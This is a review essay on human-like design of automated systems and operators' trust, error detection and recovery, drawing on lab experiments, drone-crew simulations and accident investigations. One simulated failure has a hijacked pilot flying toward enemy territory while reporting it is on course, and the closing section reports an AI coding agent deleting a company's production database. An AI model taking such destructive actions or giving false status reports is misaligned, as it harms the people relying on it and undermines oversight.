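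People blamed Iris less than the nameless self-driving car but more than the ordinary car. The blame score covered the car, its designers and its maker, and included questions about punishment, such as whether the car should be destroyed. Johnson worries that human-like interfaces lead people to blame the machine when something goes wrong. Here the human-like features reduced blame, but the car was not at fault. The researchers reason that people hold a competent driver less responsible when someone else hits their car.

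If Iris had caused the crash, drivers might have excused the error as they would a good driver's rare lapse, or held Iris more responsible because it seemed to know what it was doing. This matters for recovery because a team that excuses a machine too readily may put it back on the road without fixing the fault. The experiment did not require participants to find out what had gone wrong.

The name and voice made no difference to how long drivers looked away from the simulator, which is the closest measure to an operator's monitoring. However, drivers hardly looked away in either self-driving car, and twelve minutes in a laboratory is probably too short for anyone to get bored.

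### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people advice that they could not easily judge. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial images flash by, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and they received no feedback during the task on whether any answer was right.

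The 135 participants in the first experiment changed their answers in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 72% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 54% of the time. The robot disagreed at random, and because each question had two possible answers and participants were usually right at first, the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed.

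When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their answer and became about 16 percentage points more confident in it, even though the robot's agreement was as worthless as its disagreement. For an operator, the agreement may be more insidious, because a disagreement at least gives her a reason to look again.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, varied how human-like the robot was. The most human-like version was an animated humanoid with a face, gestures and lively speech. Another version spoke the same lines but was an inert machine with a camera. The least human-like version looked the same as that machine but gave its verdicts in a text box.

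| | Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | Human-likeness rating (1–5) | Intelligence rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that reacted to them | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Machine that reacted to them | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Machine with a text box | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

The researchers report a modest effect of human-likeness on people's identifications and a borderline effect on their decisions to fire. The humanoid changed people's minds about three percentage points more often than the text box did. People deferred to a text box that responded at random about two times in three, so replacing the humanoid with a text box would have left nearly all of this deference in place.

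Holbrook and colleagues point out that even three points could matter when many lives depend on the decisions. That is fair, but their designs may have differed too little for a proper test. The humanoid scored below the midpoint for human-likeness and only 0.3 points above the text box. People also considered all three robots about equally intelligent, so we would expect a small difference if perceived competence is what makes people give way.

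Participants who rated a robot as more intelligent did change their answers more often. But they gave these ratings after the mission, so some may have rated the robot as intelligent because they had just deferred to it several times. The experiment also doesn't test trust resilience, because participants never knew they had seen an error.

### Who noticed the errors?

Recovery depends first on whether the operator notices that something is wrong. Liking, stated trust and reliance are poor measures of this. Suppose half of a machine's advice is wrong. One person accepts all the good advice and 40% of the bad, and another accepts 70% of each. Both accept 70% of the advice overall, so they rely on the machine equally, but only the first is more likely to reject advice when it is wrong.

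The table compares human-like designs with plainer ones in the four studies that reported people's behaviour most clearly. For Waytz, Heafner and Epley, the plainer design is the nameless self-driving car. A dash means the outcome was not among the study's main results.

| Study | Liking | Stated trust | Reliance or other behaviour | Telling good advice from bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulms and Kopp | — | Higher | Took advice equally often | Measured indirectly; no effect of design |
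| Waytz, Heafner and Epley | No clear difference | No clear difference | Calmer in a crash, equally attentive | Not measured |
| Holbrook and colleagues | No clear difference | — | Gave way about 3 points more often | Measured through accuracy, which fell with every robot |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | — | No overall difference | Wrote more, entrusted the same amount | Not measured |

Only two of these studies come close to measuring error detection. In Kulms and Kopp's experiment, people responded to the quality of the advice regardless of how the agent looked, so they must have been able to judge that quality to some extent. In the drone missions, when the robot disagreed, people whose first answer was wrong were somewhat more likely to change it than people whose first answer was right. They could partly tell good corrections from bad, but not well enough to make up for how often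 they gave in to the robot. The vocabulary task could also show whether participants had this ability, because they guessed each word before seeing the agent's answer, but its published results are about trust.

None of these experiments asked people where they expected the next error to occur. A participant could trust Iris because she expected it to reason like a human driver, or because the voice relaxed her, and the trust measures would be the same. So even the clearest effects of human-like design on trust don't show that it gave anyone a wrong mental model.

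Errors were also easier to notice in the advice experiments than they are in most operators' work. Participants received advice one item at a time and were asked whether to accept each item. The analyst gets no such prompt when her software finds no truck in a snowy field.

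## Simulated missions with a teammate that fails

Researchers at Arizona State University have built a drone simulation in which a crew has to notice a failure for itself, work out what is wrong and get the mission going again.

The crew's task is to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and passes on the speed and altitude limits for each target. The pilot flies the drone and agrees on a speed and altitude with the photographer, who takes the picture and tells the others whether it is any good. Each of them sees only part of the information, and they communicate by text message. The navigator and photographer are participants in the experiment, and the pilot is the synthetic teammate.

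### From a software pilot to a human one

The first synthetic pilot was real software that the US Air Force Research Laboratory built on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and thinking. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a test of it with 30 crews. Ten crews flew with the software, ten with a novice human pilot, and ten with an experimenter who asked for information and passed it on at the right moments.

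| Pilot | Crew's mission score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 293 | 608 | 820 |
| Novice | 249 | 765 | 866 |
| Expert | 398 | 854 | 939 |

Each score is out of 1,000. The software crews did about as well as the novice crews over a whole mission, since the difference between 293 and 249 could be due to chance. But the software was a worse pilot than a novice, and its crews were less efficient at the targets. The crews with the expert pilot were much more likely than either of the other groups to deal with unexpected events, such as a new target.

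The software pilot stopped communicating in four of its 50 missions, even though its crewmates were sending it clear messages on time. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores for these missions as missing and estimated them statistically. That makes sense if the aim is to judge the software when it works. But these were unplanned failures of a real machine, so it is a pity the report doesn't describe how the crews handled them.

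Real software is hard to use for studying recovery because it doesn't fail at the same point for every crew. The later experiments therefore used a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a trained experimenter in another room flew the drone, using a limited vocabulary like the software's, while participants believed that the pilot was a program. The method let the researchers schedule each failure, but the failures were based on their idea of how such a program might go wrong.

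### Twenty-two crews, ten missions

*The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cohen, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that bears most directly on humanising. Forty-four people formed 22 crews and flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures. Each of the other nine had one display failure and one pilot failure, and the last also ended with a cyber-attack.

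Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, used similar failures in a later experiment and set out what each one required of the crew:

| Failure | Example | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Display failure | The photographer's screen loses the flight information | Pass on the information from somebody else's screen |
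| Pilot failure | The pilot keeps asking for information it already has, or sets the wrong speed and altitude | Keep sending the correct information until the pilot acts on it |
| Cyber-attack | The pilot heads for an enemy site but reports that it is on course | Alert an intelligence contact outside the crew and get back on course |

The attack in Cohen and colleagues' experiment could be especially confusing. The pilot might ask the crew about the next target while already flying towards hostile territory. If the crew corrected the pilot, it might report that it was following their instructions but carry on as before.

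Over the missions, the crews got better at overcoming display failures and worse at overcoming pilot failures, though overall they overcame roughly equal proportions of each. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) reports that they handled the cyber-attack poorly. This overview counts 20 crews instead of 22.

*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) offers one clue to why the two trends went in opposite directions. When conditions got worse, the two humans trusted each other more and sent each other more information without being asked, while trust and unprompted sharing between the humans and the AI pilot fell. Turning to each other helps the humans get round a blank screen, but it is a bad way to deal with a pilot that needs somebody to repeat the altitude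 a third time. If this explanation is right, the crews got worse at handling pilot failures partly because they had given up on the pilot, which could have happened whether or not they thought of it as a person.

Trust in the pilot shows a similar pattern. After each session, participants in Cohen and colleagues' experiment rated seven statements about trust and how human the pilot seemed. Photographers initially trusted the pilot more than navigators did, but by the end of the second session their trust had fallen (p = 0.048) and the difference between the roles was no longer significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that photographers learned more about the pilot's weaknesses because they had to negotiate with it, whereas navigators mostly sent it information. Ratings of how human the pilot seemed didn't change significantly.

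In the same simulation, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, found that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than other crews did. Distrust may have made those crews perform worse, but repeated failures with the pilot could also have given them good reason to distrust it.

### Counting "please" and "it"

To measure humanising without questionnaires, Cohen and colleagues had two experimenters code the crews' messages as they came in. A message counted as humanising if the sender called the pilot "he", "she" or "they", attributed a human-like state to it ("What do you feel?"), or addressed it politely with words such as "please" or "sorry". A message counted as objectifying if the sender called the pilot "it" or "synthetic agent".

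This method is clever because it records what people say during a failure instead of what they remember hours later. Participants had a crib sheet of phrases the pilot would understand, and it contained neither kind of wording, so they must have added these words themselves.

Still, the measure is rough. The two coders' agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.51 for humanising messages and 0.74 for objectifying ones. Politeness is also a doubtful sign of humanising, given Nass and Moon's argument that people are polite to computers out of habit. And a navigator who writes "it isn't listening to me" is arguably humanising and objectifying the machine in the same message.

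The results were as follows. Cohen and colleagues first tested whether the crews' wording differed across the ten missions at all, and found no significant difference (p = 0.13). Nor was there a significant difference between the amounts of humanising and objectifying (p = 0.21), or in how the two changed over time (p = 0.13). They then compared pairs of missions, which they describe as exploratory, and reported seven differences:

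| Kind of wording | Missions compared | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanising | 2 and 8 | Fell | 0.036 |
| Humanising | 2 and 9 | Fell | 0.039 |
| Humanising | 8 and 10 | Rose | 0.045 |
| Humanising | 9 and 10 | Rose | 0.011 |
| Objectifying | 1 and 4 | Rose | 0.018 |
| Objectifying | 1 and 10 | Rose | 0.004 |
| Objectifying | 4 and 10 | Rose | 0.008 |

Ten missions make 45 possible pairs, so with two kinds of wording there are 90 comparisons. Even if nothing had really changed, we would expect about four or five of them to fall below p = 0.05. The usual strict correction for 90 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.0006, and none of the seven comes close. That correction is harsh here because the comparisons overlap, but the table is still better treated as a suggestion for the next experiment than as a finding.

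Both kinds of wording rose in the last mission, which is odd if they are opposites. The navigator and photographer may simply have talked about the pilot more. A navigator giving the pilot an altitude doesn't need a pronoun for it, but when the drone heads for enemy territory, she and the photographer have to discuss the pilot with each other. "Why is he turning?" and "Why is it turning?" would then both become more common, even if nobody's idea of the pilot had changed.

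Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could one day monitor such wording and respond when people start to treat it more like an object, for example by explaining or apologising for its errors. This seems premature and possibly harmful. In their experiment, people sensibly lost trust in the pilot as it kept failing. An apology that restored their trust without repairing the pilot would have made their judgement worse.

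### Did humanising cause the failures, or the reverse?

Even if the changes in wording were real, they wouldn't show that humanising the pilot made the crews worse at recovering. From the second mission to the ninth, the crews humanised the pilot less but got worse at overcoming its failures, the opposite of what we would expect if humanising were the cause.

Only the last mission fits the claim, with more humanising and a badly handled attack. But that mission was also the busiest, and the only one in which anyone hijacked the pilot. Either difference could have affected both how people wrote and how well they coped.

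It would be more useful to compare crews and see whether those that humanised the pilot most were the worst at recovering from its failures. Cohen and colleagues don't report this comparison. With 22 crews, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a link only if the correlation was about 0.57, which is very strong for this kind of research. Even if they had found one, a crew's poor record could have shaped how it talked.

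Cohen and colleagues favour something like this last reading. They propose that the crews began to see the pilot as less human and more like a tool as they noticed more of its failures and overcame fewer of them. They also cite a robot experiment by Salem and colleagues that suggests the opposite, possibly because odd behaviour made the robot seem more alive. Unpredictable gadgets also seemed slightly more human in the experiments by Waytz and colleagues. Perhaps a machine seems alive when it fails in a new way, but starts to seem broken after repeating the same failure several times. That would fit both the decline and the jump in the last mission, but an explanation this flexible could fit many different results, so it would need a separate test.

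The attack is also an awkward test of the claim because, in the scenario, a hostile person really was behind the pilot's behaviour. A photographer who thought "he's lying to us" had a more accurate mental model than one who thought the program had misread a message, and she was more likely to call for outside help. Anyone who had learned from nine missions of pilot failures to be patient and repeat the instruction would have kept repeating it until the pilot reached the enemy site.

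### Crews that recover better

Other experiments in the same programme suggest that recovery depends heavily on how the crew shares information. Demir, McNeese and Cooke measured how regular the timing of each crew's messages was. Crews with the software pilot fell into rigid patterns, while crews with a novice pilot had hardly any pattern. Crews with the expert pilot were in between and performed best.

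Demir and colleagues illustrate the difference with two crews in the final mission of the ten-mission experiment. In the better crew, all three members wrote more during each failure, and they overcame every failure, including the attack. In the other crew, the navigator sent nothing during the pilot failure, and the photographer may not have noticed the attack. The overview calls the better crew's communication more rigid, although its figures (48% regular, compared with 54% for the other crew) suggest the opposite, and two crews are too few to settle the matter.

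Johnson and colleagues tested coordination in an experiment with 30 new crews. Ten crews received each of three kinds of training, and all then flew five missions. The first group had standard training. For the second, the pilot set a good example during a practice mission by sending or asking for essential information after 20 seconds, instead of the 60 in the standard script. The researchers told the third group that the pilot was still in development, that it made mistakes and that they would have to persist with it. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted the crew to resend the message.

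Contrary to the researchers' expectations, coordination training did not help crews with display failures, and the warning did not help them with pilot failures. Crews with coordination training did, however, overcome more pilot failures than the standard group (p = 0.024). One possible reason is that crews had only seven minutes to overcome most of these failures, so those who shared information early had more time left to repeat themselves.

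The warning had no clear effect on performance. By the end, the warned crews were more likely than the others to agree that they trusted the pilot, but a longer questionnaire about its ability, integrity and goodwill showed no significant difference. Johnson and colleagues interpret the first result as better-calibrated trust. It could equally be trust resilience, since the warned crews trusted the pilot more without clearly performing better. They learned from the warning that the pilot would fail and what to do about it, but not where it would fail, so the warning did little to help them predict particular errors.

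This experiment is more informative about recovery than the one with 22 crews because the researchers assigned crews to training at random. But it is small: the analysis covered only 30 pilot failures for each kind of training, three per crew including the cyber-attack. The researchers also recorded humanising and objectifying messages but didn't analyse them.

### Mistaking a person for a machine

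Cooke and colleagues' 2016 report describes an earlier experiment that is the closest this programme comes to a randomised test of humanising. Twenty crews flew five missions with an ordinary participant as pilot, who could write whatever they liked. Researchers told half of the crews that the pilot was a person at another site and the other half that it was a computer program.

Crews who expected a person and crews who expected a program had almost identical average mission scores, at 259 and 256. By the end, the crews who expected a program found the work less demanding, and they thought more highly of the pilot. They also gave more suggestions (696 in total, compared with 511). Cooke and colleagues read this as a wish to control the automation, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance.

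The 2019 overview adds that the crews who expected a program planned less and were less efficient at the targets. It also says the other crews had met their pilot while signing the consent forms, whereas the 2016 report says they were told the pilot was somewhere else. If they had met, that alone might have made planning easier.

The deception also may not have worked. Afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers in the "program" group said they had suspected the pilot was human. But the question was leading, and Cooke and colleagues couldn't tell how many had really suspected it.

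Even if everybody believed the story, the experiment tests the reverse of the usual worry. The pilot was a person, so the crews who expected a program had the wrong mental model. Their weaker planning is some evidence that a wrong idea of a teammate can do harm, but it can't show what happens when people expect a program to behave like a person.

The experiment also provides no evidence about recovery. The researchers planned several interruptions, mostly cuts in communication between crew members, but the crews hardly noticed them because slow replies are normal in a text chat. The report gives no results for how the crews responded.

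### What a direct test would need

Researchers could run a direct test in the simulation with few changes. Every crew would fly with the same scripted pilot and meet the same failures, but for half the crews the pilot would have a name, a chatty manner and first-person messages, and for the rest it would be plain. The researchers would check whether the first group humanised the pilot more, and before each mission they would ask everyone to predict where the pilot would fail. The predictions matter because, under the four-link claim, humanising does harm by creating wrong expectations. If the crews with the chatty pilot recovered less often but predicted its failures just as well, the cause would be something else, such as a reluctance to correct it.

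It would take more crews than these experiments had. Suppose that crews with the plain pilot overcome 60% of its failures and crews with the chatty one overcome 40%, which would be a large effect. If each crew met nine pilot failures, and crews differed moderately in skill, the researchers would need roughly 28 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. (This assumes a correlation of 0.2 between the results of any two failures in the same crew.)

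Researchers would also have to choose the failures carefully. A machine pilot that forgets an altitude when several messages arrive at once is failing much as an overloaded person would, so a crew that thought of it as a person might handle the failure fairly well. The fairest test would include both failures like this and ones no human pilot would commit, such as handling a long list of changes perfectly and then misreading one number because someone typed it with a comma.

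## Accidents and test-track studies of wrong expectations

The drone simulation recorded what crews did when a machine failed, but not what they had expected of it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues asked drivers on a test track what they had expected of the car, just after some of them had let it drive into an obstacle.

### A garbage bag in the road

The drivers were 106 Volvo employees who didn't work on automated driving. Each had to supervise a Volvo from the driver's seat as it steered itself and followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. After half an hour, the lead car swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

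In the first experiment, the car braked by itself for an obstacle. The researchers had told the 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them no reminders, and many stopped paying attention. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver began to steer before the car braked.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. It did warn them when they looked away for too long, and the researchers told them more about its limits.

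| Reminders | What drivers learned beforehand | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | A two-page manual: the sensors have limits, so supervise throughout | 16 | 5 |
| Watch the road | Half an hour of training: the car does not detect objects on the road | 30 | 7 |
| Watch the road and hold the wheel | The same training | 30 | 9 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so neither the training nor holding the wheel clearly helped. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands on the wheel shortly beforehand.

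The drivers who crashed ran out of time partly because they were waiting for the car to act. Most of those who crashed after the training said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and one remembered thinking at first that "it might handle this". Lack of time doesn't explain the crashes well, because 55 drivers avoided the obstacle in the same three seconds.

Inattention is harder to rule out. Victor and colleagues report that all 21 drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle when they hit it. But in the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Some also said they hadn't noticed the obstacle when it first came into view on a bend, although they were looking towards it. The clearest evidence against inattention comes from the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment, who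 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds.

Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings afterwards, when those who had crashed had a reason to say they had trusted the car, but their explanations were fairly specific. Some pointed out that the car had driven without error and had kept braking correctly behind the lead car. Two thought that a car that couldn't handle such a situation wouldn't be ready for use. A few said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous, which was a reasonable assumption.

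One driver said the car "did not feel like it was unsure about the positioning". This is the closest the drivers' reported explanations come to humanising the car, and it may be only a figure of speech. The reasoning behind it resembles projecting human abilities onto the car, since a person who can hold a lane that steadily can also steer round a bag. But drivers could have expected the car to avoid the bag without thinking about people, because it had made no mistakes for half an hour. The study didn't vary how human the car seemed, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

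In the second experiment, the car had drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before reaching the bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about it. Seeing the car fail at one thing apparently didn't teach every driver to expect other failures, or else their trust recovered within those 15 minutes.

### Two hands-free crashes

Much the same situation has killed people on public roads. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two crashes from early 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches for hazards. In each crash, a car ahead swerved round a stationary vehicle, which the Ford then hit at more than 70 mph. The investigators found no record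 that the driver or the system had braked or steered. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia.

Inattention played a much larger part here than on the test track. The San Antonio driver kept looking at the infotainment screen. A camera was supposed to catch this, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The camera in her car could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

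The NTSB also blames "overreliance on automation" in both crashes. For San Antonio, it describes this as depending too much on the system and failing to monitor it. This describes what the driver did, but not what the driver expected. The driver might have believed that the car would brake for anything in its lane, but people also text while driving ordinary cars, which they know will not brake for them. Anyone who expected the Ford to stop was wrong, since the investigators concluded that both situations were probably beyond its collision-avoidance systems.

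Hands-free driving may itself delay reactions. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to respond to hazards later under this kind of partial automation than when they drove manually. In the two Ford crashes, the drivers ahead managed to swerve, though one then lost control and hit a barrier, so even an attentive driver probably had little time to react.

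The NTSB's findings include no evidence that either driver thought of the car as a person. The name BlueCruise doesn't show how the drivers thought of the car, and a human name wouldn't have shown it either.

### An airliner that no longer held its speed

Professional pilots know their automation far better than most drivers do, but they can still misjudge it. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The NTSB published its report in 2014.

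The aircraft was too high on its approach. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster, but the aircraft instead began to climb towards a higher altitude set earlier. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which controls engine power, into a "hold" mode in which it no longer maintained speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots instead of the required 137.

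The crash involved an automation surprise. The pilot expected the autothrottle to keep the speed up, and in most other modes it would have added power to do so. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not explained the autothrottle's complexities well enough, which made such a mistake more likely.

A wrong expectation alone would not have caused the crash. The speed was on the instruments in front of all three pilots, and the investigators criticised them for not monitoring it. The pilots also had more time than the drivers on the test track. At about 200 feet they realised they were too low and too slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. Fatigue probably contributed.

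To make this mistake, the pilot only had to assume that the autothrottle would behave in one mode as it did in the others, even if he never thought of it as a person.

### A drone that had not landed

Watchkeeper is a British military surveillance drone that lands automatically while a crew supervises from a ground station. In June 2018, a crew in training at West Wales Airport cut the engine of Watchkeeper WK050 while it was 40 feet in the air, because they believed it was rolling across the grass. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *Maritime autonomous surface ships*, reconstructed the accident from the official investigation to find lessons for the designers of uncrewed ships.

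The drone had touched the runway, but its landing system didn't detect the contact, so it aborted the landing and began to climb for another attempt, as designed. Meanwhile, the drone had drifted off the runway. The crew's video showed grass that looked still to them, and air traffic control had just told them that the drone was down. Four seconds after the automatic abort, the pilot ordered an abort manually and got no response. Two seconds later he cut the engine, and the drone glided across a road into a tree.

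The crew's model of how the drone worked may have been good. They knew from earlier trials that it lost speed quickly on grass and that they had to cut the engine promptly. Cutting the engine would have been reasonable if the drone had landed, but they were wrong about its current state.

The crew were staring at the video, so they were not inattentive in the ordinary sense. But the video came from a reconnaissance camera, which was facing backwards because the crew had stowed it to protect the lens. The landing display showed that the system had aborted, but the alert was easy to miss, and the crew had six seconds to look away from a convincing picture and find it. The poor display and lack of time therefore explain more of this accident than of any other case here.

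Lynch and colleagues had to infer some of the crew's thinking. They worked with four specialists from the accident report, and say only that certain messages "may have" suggested a normal landing. Their reconstruction contains no evidence of humanising.

### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is a US air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

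The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, said that the battery followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have marked it as an ally, had failed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists other contributing factors, including the criteria the system used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, the battery crew's training, and the fact that the battery was operating on its own. The battery crew had few ways to check the classification.

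After this, commanders put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before a battery fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on the system since the 1970s and helped to assess the shootings. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found the F-18.

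The director may have expected the software to wait for the order to fire, as a human gunner told to get ready would have. This is the only point in the Patriot record where humanising could have contributed. However, Hawley's simpler explanation is that the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

More broadly, the crews believed that the system was right. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined. Hawley adds that the Army had cut training and put less experienced people in the crews after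 the 1991 Gulf War, where Patriot seemed to have done well.

The crews also had little time to think. The general who asked for Hawley's help described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Defense Science Board also judged the displays and operating procedures poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which stopping to question each alarm could be fatal.

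Trusting the system was a reasonable policy for that kind of war. In Iraq, the trouble was the number of friendly aircraft. The batteries engaged nine real ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system wrongly treats a fraction $f$ of these flights as missiles, the share of its missile alarms that are false is

$\dfrac{41{,}000f}{41{,}000f + 9}$

Two wrong engagements work out at about one for every 20,000 flights, which sounds like excellent performance. Yet it makes 2 out of 11 engagements wrong, or 18%. For 99% of missile alarms to be real, the system would have to err less than once in about 450,000 flights. (This is a rough way of counting, because the false track in the second shooting came from interference rather than from the aircraft itself.)

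So an operator could have known exactly how rarely the software made mistakes and still have trusted its alarms far too much. To judge an alarm, she also needed to know how many friendly aircraft were in the sky for each enemy missile. Humanising doesn't explain this excessive trust either, since Hawley describes a belief that the system was always right, and few people believe that about their colleagues.

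### Separating the causes

| Case | Wrong expectation | Inattention | Poor display | Lack of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | Most drivers who crashed trusted the car to cope | Some drivers glanced away | The car gave no obstacle warning, by design | Three seconds, enough for most |
| Ford crashes | Inferred from behaviour | Strong evidence | The camera failed to catch it | Probably short |
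| Flight 214 | The autothrottle would hold the speed | Nobody watched the speed closely | Mode shown but badly explained | Enough, until the last moments |
| Watchkeeper | The drone was on the ground | Attention on the wrong screen | Alert easy to miss | Six seconds |
| Tornado | The missile classification was right | No clear evidence | Poor match for the conditions | Very short |
| F-18 | The launchers would wait for an order | Possible lapse of memory | Poor match for the conditions | Very short |

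These causes affect one another. A driver who expects the car to cope has less reason to watch the road, and a pilot who expects the autothrottle to hold the speed has less reason to check it. A display that hides a change of mode can create the wrong expectation. The shares of blame given to each cause therefore need not add up to 100%.

When the record shows where operators got an expectation, they usually got it from the machine itself or from what they had been taught about it. Drivers generalised from half an hour of good driving by the car, and the airline pilot generalised from other modes of the same autothrottle. The Patriot crews relied on their training and on the system's reputation. These cases support the claim that a wrong mental model can harm recovery. They also show that operators can form such a model without humanising the machine, so a ban on human-like design would probably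 have prevented none of these accidents.

### What accident reports leave out

An army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this judgement hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He doubts the launch crew even knew they had engaged an aircraft. An investigator who knows the target was an F-18 can tell which clues mattered, but the crew had to find them among everything else on their screens while they thought a missile was coming.

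Hawley's own account also needs some care. He describes the shootings as incidents waiting to happen, and he had warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, 11 years before they occurred, so the warning wasn't hindsight. But a warning is more likely to come true if it includes no prediction of when or how often something will go wrong.

Lynch and colleagues try to avoid hindsight by asking why each decision made sense to the drone's crew at the time. This is fairer to the crew, but an ingenious analyst can find a mental model that makes almost any action look sensible, and the main evidence that the crew held that model is then the actions it is meant to explain. Explaining the Ford crashes by "overreliance" has a similar weakness.

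A more serious problem is selection, because accident reports cover only people who had accidents. To learn whether a wrong expectation makes accidents more likely, investigators would have to compare the number of accidents among operators who hold it and operators who don't. The test-track study is the exception among these cases, because the researchers also questioned the 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle. Those drivers' trust ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.6 among those who crashed. Some of the drivers who avoided the obstacle must therefore have trusted the car a good deal.

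The Patriot crews' trust in the software contributed to the mistaken shootdowns of the Tornado and the F-18, but it also helped them engage nine missiles in the little time they had. The Defense Science Board counts eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. If the crews had distrusted every alarm, as the two shootdowns alone might suggest they should, the results against those missiles could have been worse.

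Even reviews of many accidents give a poor record of what operators expected the machine to do. Lynch and colleagues cite a review of 68 US military drone accidents that classed 38% of the causal factors as unsafe acts, and 53% of those (about a fifth of all the factors) as errors of judgement or decision. But "error of judgement" covers a pilot who misunderstood the drone, one who misread the weather, and one who understood both and took a bad risk.

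The same limits apply to the lack of evidence for humanising. Investigators ask what an operator saw, knew and did. They have little reason to ask whether she thought of the autothrottle as a colleague, and she has little reason to volunteer it. Suppose that humanising had played a part in all six accidents described here, counting the two Ford crashes and the two Patriot shootings separately, and that each investigation had a 10% chance of recording it. The chance that none of the six would mention it is

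$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$

so we would see this silence about half the time even if humanising had been involved in every case. If the chance of recording it were 50%, six silent reports would be very unlikely (under 2%). Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

Investigators could learn more by asking surviving operators, before showing them any recorded data, what they expected the machine to do and what they would have expected a competent person to do in its place. They would need to ask the same questions of operators who had used the same machine without an accident. If the operators who had accidents gave the same answer to both questions more often than the others did, that would be some evidence for human projection, though not yet for humanising.

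## Asking a failed AI agent what went wrong

Unlike the pilots of flight 214, who couldn't ask the autothrottle why it had stopped holding their speed, an operator whose AI agent has failed can ask it what went wrong and will usually get a fluent answer within seconds. The answer may cover what the agent did, what caused the failure, what the agent was "thinking" and whether the damage can be repaired. How much the operator should believe the answer depends on which of these she wants to know.

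### Nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers rely on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

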